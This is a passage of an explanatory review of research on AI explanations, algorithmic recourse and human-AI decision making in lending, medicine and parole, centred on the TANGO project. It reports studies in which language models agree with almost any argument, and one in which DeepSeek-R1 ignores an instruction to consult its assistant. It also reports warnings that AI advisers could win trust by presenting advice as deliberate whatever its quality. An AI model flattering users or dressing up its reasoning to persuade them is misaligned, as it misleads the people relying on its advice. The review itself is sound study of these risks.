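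- **Intermediate features.** The doctor names something that the raw data does not list, such as an irregular heart rhythm, and labels examples of it.
- **Free text.** A teacher who prefers one of two explanations writes that its vocabulary suits younger pupils.

They also extend Frank's challenge into a longer exchange. Suppose the officer approves applicant X, and the system shows that the officer refused Y, who is very similar. The officer replies that X has been in the same job much longer. The system can accept this reason, or look for a third applicant whom the officer refused despite an equally long job history, and challenge the approval again. From each answer, the model learns something about how the officer separates approvals from refusals.

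Using these answers is harder than collecting them. A decision tree could put job history at the top, but job history would then affect every applicant, and the officer meant it only for cases like X. Splitting the answer into "X because of a long job history" and "Y because of a short one" loses the fact that X and Y were otherwise alike. Experts may also give conflicting weights, and Dix and colleagues suggest grouping cases by the reasoning behind them so that the model can learn more than one valid approach.

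Nobody has tested these proposals. The first planned step is to add feature constraints and weights to Query-by-Browsing, an older system in which users mark the database records they want and the software works out a query. Dix and colleagues warn that a system capable of meaningful dialogue may become more persuasive, and that a technology company could control the value of what hospital or school staff had taught the system.

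### Negotiating a way out of a refusal

Applicants have reasons of their own. One may find it easy to borrow less but impossible to change jobs, while for another it is the reverse. Algorithmic recourse looks for the cheapest set of changes that would reverse a decision:

I* = argmin c(I, x, w), subject to h(I(x)) ≠ h(x)

Here x is the applicant, I is a plan, h is the model's decision and c is the cost of the plan. The cost depends on w, the applicant's preferences, which the system does not know at first. People find it hard to put numbers on their preferences, so *Personalized Algorithmic Recourse with Preference Elicitation* (2022) presents PEAR, a method that estimates these preferences from the applicant's feedback on suggested plans.

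Esfahani, De Toni and colleagues (2024) turned a similar method into an interface and tested it in *Exploiting Preference Elicitation in Interactive and User-centered Algorithmic Recourse*. The guided version shows one plan at a time. The user rates it, marks how achievable each change is, then accepts it or asks for another. The exploratory version, used for comparison, can show several plans and lets users set limits on any feature they could change, but it does not learn their preferences.

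Twelve people, recruited through local university students, played fictional applicants and used both versions to reverse a loan refusal. They then rated each version on six qualities, including efficiency and ease of use. None of the differences was statistically significant. Some participants commented that the guided version was quicker and the exploratory one more exciting, though nobody made much use of the exploratory version's extra freedom.

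Esfahani and colleagues also report that participants who spent longer on the guided version tended to like it more, while those who spent longer on the exploratory version tended to like it less. This is weak evidence from twelve people, and one of the published correlations is 2.6, although a correlation cannot exceed 1. The researchers suggest combining the two designs.

The researchers acknowledge the small sample and the participants' lack of experience with lending. Role-play is also a problem because the method is meant to discover what a person finds difficult, and the participants had to invent that for someone else. The study did not measure whether the guided version produced better plans.

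### Arguing with a language model

Conversation seems the most natural way to question a reason, and large language models allow it without special forms or sliders. In *Can LLMs Correct Physicians, Yet?*, Sayin, Minervini and colleagues (2024) examined whether such models can correct a doctor, using 445 yes-or-no questions based on medical research abstracts. Before answering, each model saw a simulated physician's answer, in some tests with a supporting argument. GPT-4 wrote these arguments, including plausible ones for wrong answers.

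The prompts also contained example conversations, in four different arrangements. The table gives the range of the models' accuracy across these arrangements.

| Simulated physician | Llama 2 | Meditron | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives no answer | 79–81% | 81–85% | 84% |
| Always right, no argument | 83–96% | 22–97% | 43–70% |
| Always wrong, no argument | 14–57% | 7–79% | 85–95% |
| Always right, with argument | 97–99% | 2–100% | 87–96% |
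| Always wrong, with argument | 0–5% | 4–99% | 50–60% |

The paper's best-known result concerns a physician who answers "no" to everything and is therefore right 38% of the time. Mistral reached up to 74% accuracy in this test, but it scored 84% when it saw no physician's answer, so the exchange lowered its accuracy. A model that disagrees often will correct many errors but also dispute many correct answers. Mistral did contradict physicians who were right, and its accuracy fell to between 43% and 70% when they gave no argument.

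Llama 2 had the opposite weakness and agreed with almost any argument. Meditron, a model trained for medicine, mostly followed the example conversations. In one arrangement, it contradicted nearly every physician who gave an argument, right or wrong. In further tests with physicians who were right 70% to 95% of the time, no model scored higher than both the physician and the model working alone.

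Sayin and colleagues measured the models' answers, but not whether those answers would have changed a physician's mind. Their main tests also used small models that are now far out of date. Newer models know much more but still have difficulty with interaction. *Are LLMs Ready to Assist Physicians?* (2026) tested leading models in 324 sessions that involved a physician's requests, a patient record system and a simulated patient. The models were unreliable, particularly at working out what the physician wanted and handling ambiguous answers from patients.

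TANGO researchers have since moved from single replies to longer conversations. In *MedSyn*, Sayin, Baris Schlicht and colleagues (2025) had one language model play a chief physician who knew only the patient's main complaint, and another play an assistant who had the full clinical note. The two models discussed the case until the one playing the physician was ready to write a diagnosis. The researchers tested this on 1,000 hospital records and compared the resulting diagnosis codes with those in the records.

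When Llama 3 played the physician, 30% of the disease categories it named were correct without a conversation and 37% were correct with one. Gemma 2 improved from 26% to 38%. DeepSeek-R1 rarely consulted the assistant, although it was instructed to, and did not improve. All the models missed most of the recorded conditions, partly because the records also listed old and chronic illnesses unrelated to the complaint.

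The gains do not show that discussion improved the reasoning, because the conversation also gave the simulated physician access to the clinical note. When Llama 3 read the full note, 35% of its categories were correct, and it found slightly more of the recorded conditions than it did through conversation. A fairer test would give both sides the same information and measure whether arguing about it helped. Doctors who reviewed the conversations found them useful and noted that the models had identified rare conditions a physician might overlook. As a next step, the researchers plan to replace the simulated physician with real clinicians.

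## Whether explanations improve human decisions

The doctors who reviewed MedSyn's conversations found them useful, but this does not show that the system would improve their diagnoses. The two main hypotheses about explanations are that they help people catch errors, such as the clerical error in the loan example, and that they make advice more persuasive, whether it is right or wrong. Cabitza, Fregosi and colleagues (2024) discuss the second possibility as the "white box paradox", in which a persuasive explanation leads people to trust incorrect advice.

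Take a constructed example in which an officer decides 100 applications and the AI's advice is right for 80 of them.

| | Right advice followed (of 80) | Wrong advice followed (of 20) | Correct decisions (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 72 | 10 | 82 |
| Explanation helps the officer catch errors | 72 | 5 | 87 |
| Explanation makes all advice more persuasive | 76 | 15 | 81 |

In the last row, the officer agrees with the AI 91 times instead of 82 and would probably report trusting it more, but makes one more mistake. Trust and agreement therefore can't show which hypothesis is correct. Researchers have to examine responses to right and wrong advice separately, so the higher acceptance rates in Frank's simulations were not evidence of better decisions.

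### Evidence from outside the project

Early experiments gave little support to the first hypothesis. Daish and colleagues summarise two of them. Zhang and colleagues (2020) showed people which features had influenced an AI's predictions of income. This had no significant effect on trust and could make decisions less accurate. Bansal and colleagues (2021) found that people accepted advice more readily when it came with an explanation, but their decisions were no more accurate.

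In a clinical study by the Pisa group, Panigutti and colleagues (2022) gave healthcare workers advice from a diagnostic system. They found that the advice influenced the workers' judgement more when it came with an explanation, but this added influence improves decisions only if the advice is right.

Haag's (2026) meta-analysis, *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, combined results from 27 articles on tasks with a fixed set of answers, such as approving or refusing a loan. People who had AI advice with explanations did better than people with no help (4,589 participants), but only slightly better than people who had the advice without explanations (7,706 participants). Most of the benefit apparently came from the advice itself.

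Even the small gain may be an overestimate, because studies with a higher risk of bias tended to report larger gains. Haag also found no significant difference between explanations that scored features, gave counterfactuals or showed similar cases. This matters for TANGO because much of its technical work aims at better rules and counterfactuals. However, the average includes some studies that found explanations improved performance and others that found they made no difference or did harm.

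Two experiments from 2026 distinguished between correct and incorrect AI advice. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), participants followed the AI more often when it was right, so they had some ability to judge its predictions. This ability was clearest when they saw predictions without explanations. With explanations, they relied on the AI more, but much of the increase was in cases where it was wrong, and their accuracy did not meaningfully change. This fits the second hypothesis, although the comparison between correct and incorrect predictions was exploratory.

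*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports somewhat more favourable results. It measured appropriate reliance, which means following the AI when it is right and overriding it when it is wrong. Plain-language explanations raised this by 2.1 percentage points when the AI gave a single combined recommendation, and by 3.8 points when it broke its advice into parts. But the effect of explanations on how often people followed the AI did not differ measurably between right and wrong advice, so the gain is not evidence that participants became better at telling the two apart. Explanations also did not measurably reduce how often people overrode wrong advice, so this experiment does not support the second hypothesis either.

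Which hypothesis holds may depend on how much effort it takes to check an explanation. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) tested this by having people solve mazes with an AI's help. It argues that people weigh the effort of checking the AI against the effort of doing the task themselves and the reward for getting it right. If an explanation makes errors easy to spot, people have a reason to look for them.

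A person can easily check whether an applicant missed a payment, but not whether a model actually relied on the applicant's income. Checking takes more effort when the explanation is presented unclearly, a criticism the legal experts made of LORE's rules.

Cau and Spano compared explanations of single decisions with explanations of the whole model in two studies, one on loan approval and one on job applications. They measured people's accuracy and over-reliance on the AI, and found that the AI's confidence was the strongest predictor of how people performed. A loan officer may therefore pay more attention to the AI's stated confidence than to its explanation.

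Results in medicine are more encouraging but still tentative. *Integrating Explainable AI in Medical Devices* (Alattal, Khoshravan Azar and colleagues, 2025) reports the work of an expert group that the UK's medicines regulator convened. In a pilot study, local explanations increased clinicians' trust and diagnostic accuracy, but the group was concerned about over-reliance.

A neural network examined in the group's own workshops illustrates the danger. It predicted heart attacks from artificial patient records with a precision of 0.43, so 57% of the patients it flagged as high-risk did not have a heart attack in the data. A method that explains the network's outputs would produce reasons for those false alarms too.

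Donoso-Guzmán, Kacafírková and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare*, examined 82 user studies and concluded that the value of explanations still has to be proven in practice. They excluded studies that simulated the AI, because a simulation can leave out the limitations of real models and explanation methods. They also excluded studies whose participants lacked relevant knowledge, such as lay people judging breast cancer cases.

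### Parole decisions with a chart of the AI's bias

TANGO's most direct comparison of decisions with and without an explanation would have failed both of those tests. Daish and colleagues asked 48 lay people in the United States (12 Black men, 12 Black women, 12 white men and 12 white women) to decide whether to grant parole. Each participant worked under three conditions, in varying order: alone, with an AI's recommendation, and with a recommendation plus a chart of the AI's ethnic bias.

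The cases came from COMPAS, the reoffending dataset used in the tests of LORE and Frank. To remove the link between ethnicity and criminal record, the researchers assigned each criminal history to four fictional people: a Black man, a Black woman, a white man and a white woman. They added names, ages and photographs. A decision counted as correct if the participant denied parole to someone whose record showed a later offence, or granted it to someone whose record showed none.

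The chart described the AI as a whole and did not explain individual recommendations. A red line showed how biased the AI was and against which group, and bars showed how much each feature contributed. When participants pointed at a feature, a note described the practical consequences of the bias. They watched a short video about the chart before they started.

The researchers simulated both the advice and the charts. The AI recommended parole equally often for each group and was right exactly half the time. The charts were generated from random numbers, half showing high bias and half low. This gave the researchers control over what participants saw, but it also meant that a high-bias warning was as likely to accompany right advice as wrong advice. The charts could make people more cautious or more aware of ethnicity, but could not help them identify which recommendations were wrong.

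| | Alone | With AI advice | With advice and chart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions per participant | 8 | 16 | 32 |
| Accuracy | 60.2% | 59.4% | 59.8% |
| Agreement with the AI | n/a | 58.9% | 56.6% |
| Usability score (out of 100) | 75.8 | 72.8 | 65.2 |

Showing participants the chart did not significantly change accuracy or their confidence in their decisions. Agreement with the AI fell slightly with the chart, but the difference was well within what chance could produce (p = 0.305). The chart also made the system significantly harder to use.

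These averages also show how often people followed wrong advice, although Daish and colleagues do not report this. Because the advice was right exactly half the time, two formulas give the answer:

right advice followed = agreement + accuracy − 50%

wrong advice followed = agreement − accuracy + 50%

Without the chart, participants followed about 68% of the right advice and 49% of the wrong advice. With it, they followed about 66% and 47%. When they decided alone, they were wrong 40% of the time, so wrong advice increased their errors by about nine percentage points. Right advice increased their correct decisions by about eight points, and the two effects cancelled out. The chart made people slightly less willing to follow either kind of advice, but hardly changed their ability to tell right advice from wrong.

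Participants had a limited grasp of the chart, correctly identifying the amount of bias 65% of the time and its direction 60% of the time. Daish and colleagues, however, consider this a high degree of understanding.

### Could chance explain the fairness result?

The study's main positive finding is that decisions became fairer. For each participant, Daish and colleagues calculated the gap between accuracy on Black and on white parole candidates, regardless of which group was judged more accurately, and averaged these gaps. They did the same for male and female candidates. The average ethnic gap fell from 26.6 points when participants worked alone to 16.7 with AI advice and 11.1 with the chart. The average gap between the sexes fell from 24.5 to 17.2 and then 11.0. Both changes were statistically significant.

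However, participants made twice as many decisions with AI advice as they did alone, and four times as many with the chart. Gaps of this kind tend to shrink as the number of decisions grows, even if nobody is biased, because luck evens out. Someone who judges only four people from each group can easily get three right in one group and two in the other, a 25-point gap that may be pure luck.

The size of this effect can be worked out. The calculation is this reference's own and does not appear in the paper. Imagine an unbiased judge who has a 60% chance of being right about any candidate. If the judge makes n decisions about each group, the expected gap is:

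expected gap = Σᵢ Σⱼ P(i) × P(j) × |i − j| / n

Here i and j are the numbers of correct decisions about the two groups, each from 0 to n. The probability of getting exactly i right is P(i) = C(n, i) × 0.6ⁱ × 0.4ⁿ⁻ⁱ. C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i decisions out of n.

A participant working alone made eight decisions, four about each group. For the unbiased judge, the possible gaps then have these probabilities:

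| Gap in accuracy | Probability |
|---|---|
| 0 points | 28.0% |
| 25 points | 44.2% |
| 50 points | 21.3% |
| 75 points | 5.8% |
| 100 points | 0.7% |

Multiplying each gap by its probability and adding the results gives an average of 26.7 points. The same calculation for the other two conditions gives the chance figures below, next to the gaps the study measured.

| Condition | Decisions per group | Gap expected by chance | Measured ethnic gap | Measured gap between sexes |
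|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 4 | 26.7 | 26.6 | 24.5 |
| With AI advice | 8 | 19.2 | 16.7 | 17.2 |
| With advice and chart | 16 | 13.7 | 11.1 | 11.0 |

None of the measured gaps is larger than the one expected from an unbiased judge. Some are smaller, which can happen because the calculation treats all cases as equally difficult, and results vary less when some are easy and others hard. The balanced advice could also narrow the gaps, since a participant who followed every recommendation would be right exactly 50% of the time in both groups.

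Other measures in the study follow the same pattern. For example, the ethnic gap in the share of future reoffenders granted parole was 34.4 points when participants decided alone, 26.0 with advice and 19.8 with the chart. For an unbiased judge who is wrong 40% of the time, chance would produce gaps of 36.5, 26.7 and 19.2 points.

Before the experiment, Daish and colleagues used artificial data to simulate the effect of the unequal numbers of decisions, and found that the added variability was not significant. They give no figures for the simulation, so it is hard to see why its result differs from the calculation above. They also applied a strict correction for running many statistical tests, but this would not remove a difference that the design itself created.

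The calculation shows that the gaps would have shrunk by about as much if nobody had changed their behaviour. It does not prove that the participants were unbiased or that the chart had no effect. The researchers could test this with their existing data by drawing a balanced set of eight decisions from each condition and comparing the gaps again.

A similar problem may affect the other improvement they report. On average, the share of a participant's parole denials that were correct rose from 45.3% alone to 53.5% with advice and 62.8% with the chart. The first figure is surprisingly low, because half the candidates were reoffenders and participants were right about 60% of the time, so more than half of all denials must have been correct. An average of individual percentages can be lower than this overall share, because someone who makes only one denial and gets it wrong scores 0%. Such extreme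 scores are more common when people make only eight decisions, so at least part of the rise may reflect the larger number of decisions.

### Advice that seems deliberate

An explanation can also affect trust by giving people an impression of how the adviser thinks. TANGO's early finding that people place more trust in AI decisions that seem deliberate is consistent with this, but CORDIS does not cite a study or give figures for it.

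A likely source is the work of Wim De Neys, a psychologist at Université Paris Cité, which the University of Trento lists as a TANGO partner. *Humans and LLMs rate deliberation as superior to intuition* (De Neys and Raoelison, 2025) examines how people judge different styles of reasoning in 13 studies, two of them on language models. Participants read short descriptions of people who either followed their intuition or thought hard about a problem. Some descriptions also included the person's usual accuracy.

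Participants consistently rated careful thinkers more highly than intuitive ones, even when both were equally accurate. In one study, participants could win a pound by betting on someone to solve a problem; 76.8% chose the highly accurate careful thinker and 21.6% the highly accurate intuitive one. The preference also held when participants had only a few seconds to answer and had to memorise a pattern at the same time, which suggests that the preference itself is largely intuitive.

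These descriptions depicted people, not AI systems, and participants had no ongoing experience with the advisers they rated. De Neys and Raoelison still warn that human and AI advisers could exploit the preference by presenting their advice as carefully considered, whatever its quality.

*Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (2025) used reasoning from one of Google's Gemini models in an experiment. The original text was too long for participants, so the researchers had a language model shorten it to three reasons supporting the final decision. They told it to write in the first person, as if "figuring things out in the moment". The decision had already been made, so the appearance of working towards it came partly from the writing style. As the title indicates, seeing the AI's reasoning increased trust but made people less likely to contribute knowledge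 that only they had. A loan officer, for example, might know something the applicant said in an interview that isn't in the file.

Discussing a decision with an AI can reduce people's trust in it. In *Towards Human-AI Deliberation* (2024), participants who did so gave the AI an average trust rating of 4.47, compared with 5.52 from those who only received its explanations. The researchers suggest that discussion exposed more of the AI's flaws, whereas explanations alone could create an illusion of confidence. Participants who discussed the decision were also less satisfied than people who decided without AI, probably because they had to work through more disagreements.

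TANGO plans to develop systems that explain and defend their decisions in conversation. If such a system works well, users may trust it less in some cases and enjoy using it less. A trial that measured success by trust or satisfaction could therefore favour a worse system.

Passerini, Gema and colleagues (2025) argue more generally, in *Fostering effective hybrid human-LLM reasoning and decision making*, that people and language models both have biases that can hinder their work together, and that research should study the interaction instead of only trying to improve the models. One of their goals is complementary performance, where a person and an AI together do better than either would alone. Participants in the parole study did not achieve this. With AI advice, they did better than the AI, which was right half the time, but no better than they did by themselves.

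The article sets out a position but does not test it. CORDIS lists a workshop paper by Wilson, Scott and colleagues (2024), *Designing for situated AI-human decision making*, on lessons from a deployment in primary care. That setting is much closer to the project's healthcare trials than fictional parole cases are. Lessons from one deployment can help designers fit a system into a clinic's routine, but to measure the effect of explanations, researchers would also need comparable decisions that clinicians made without them.
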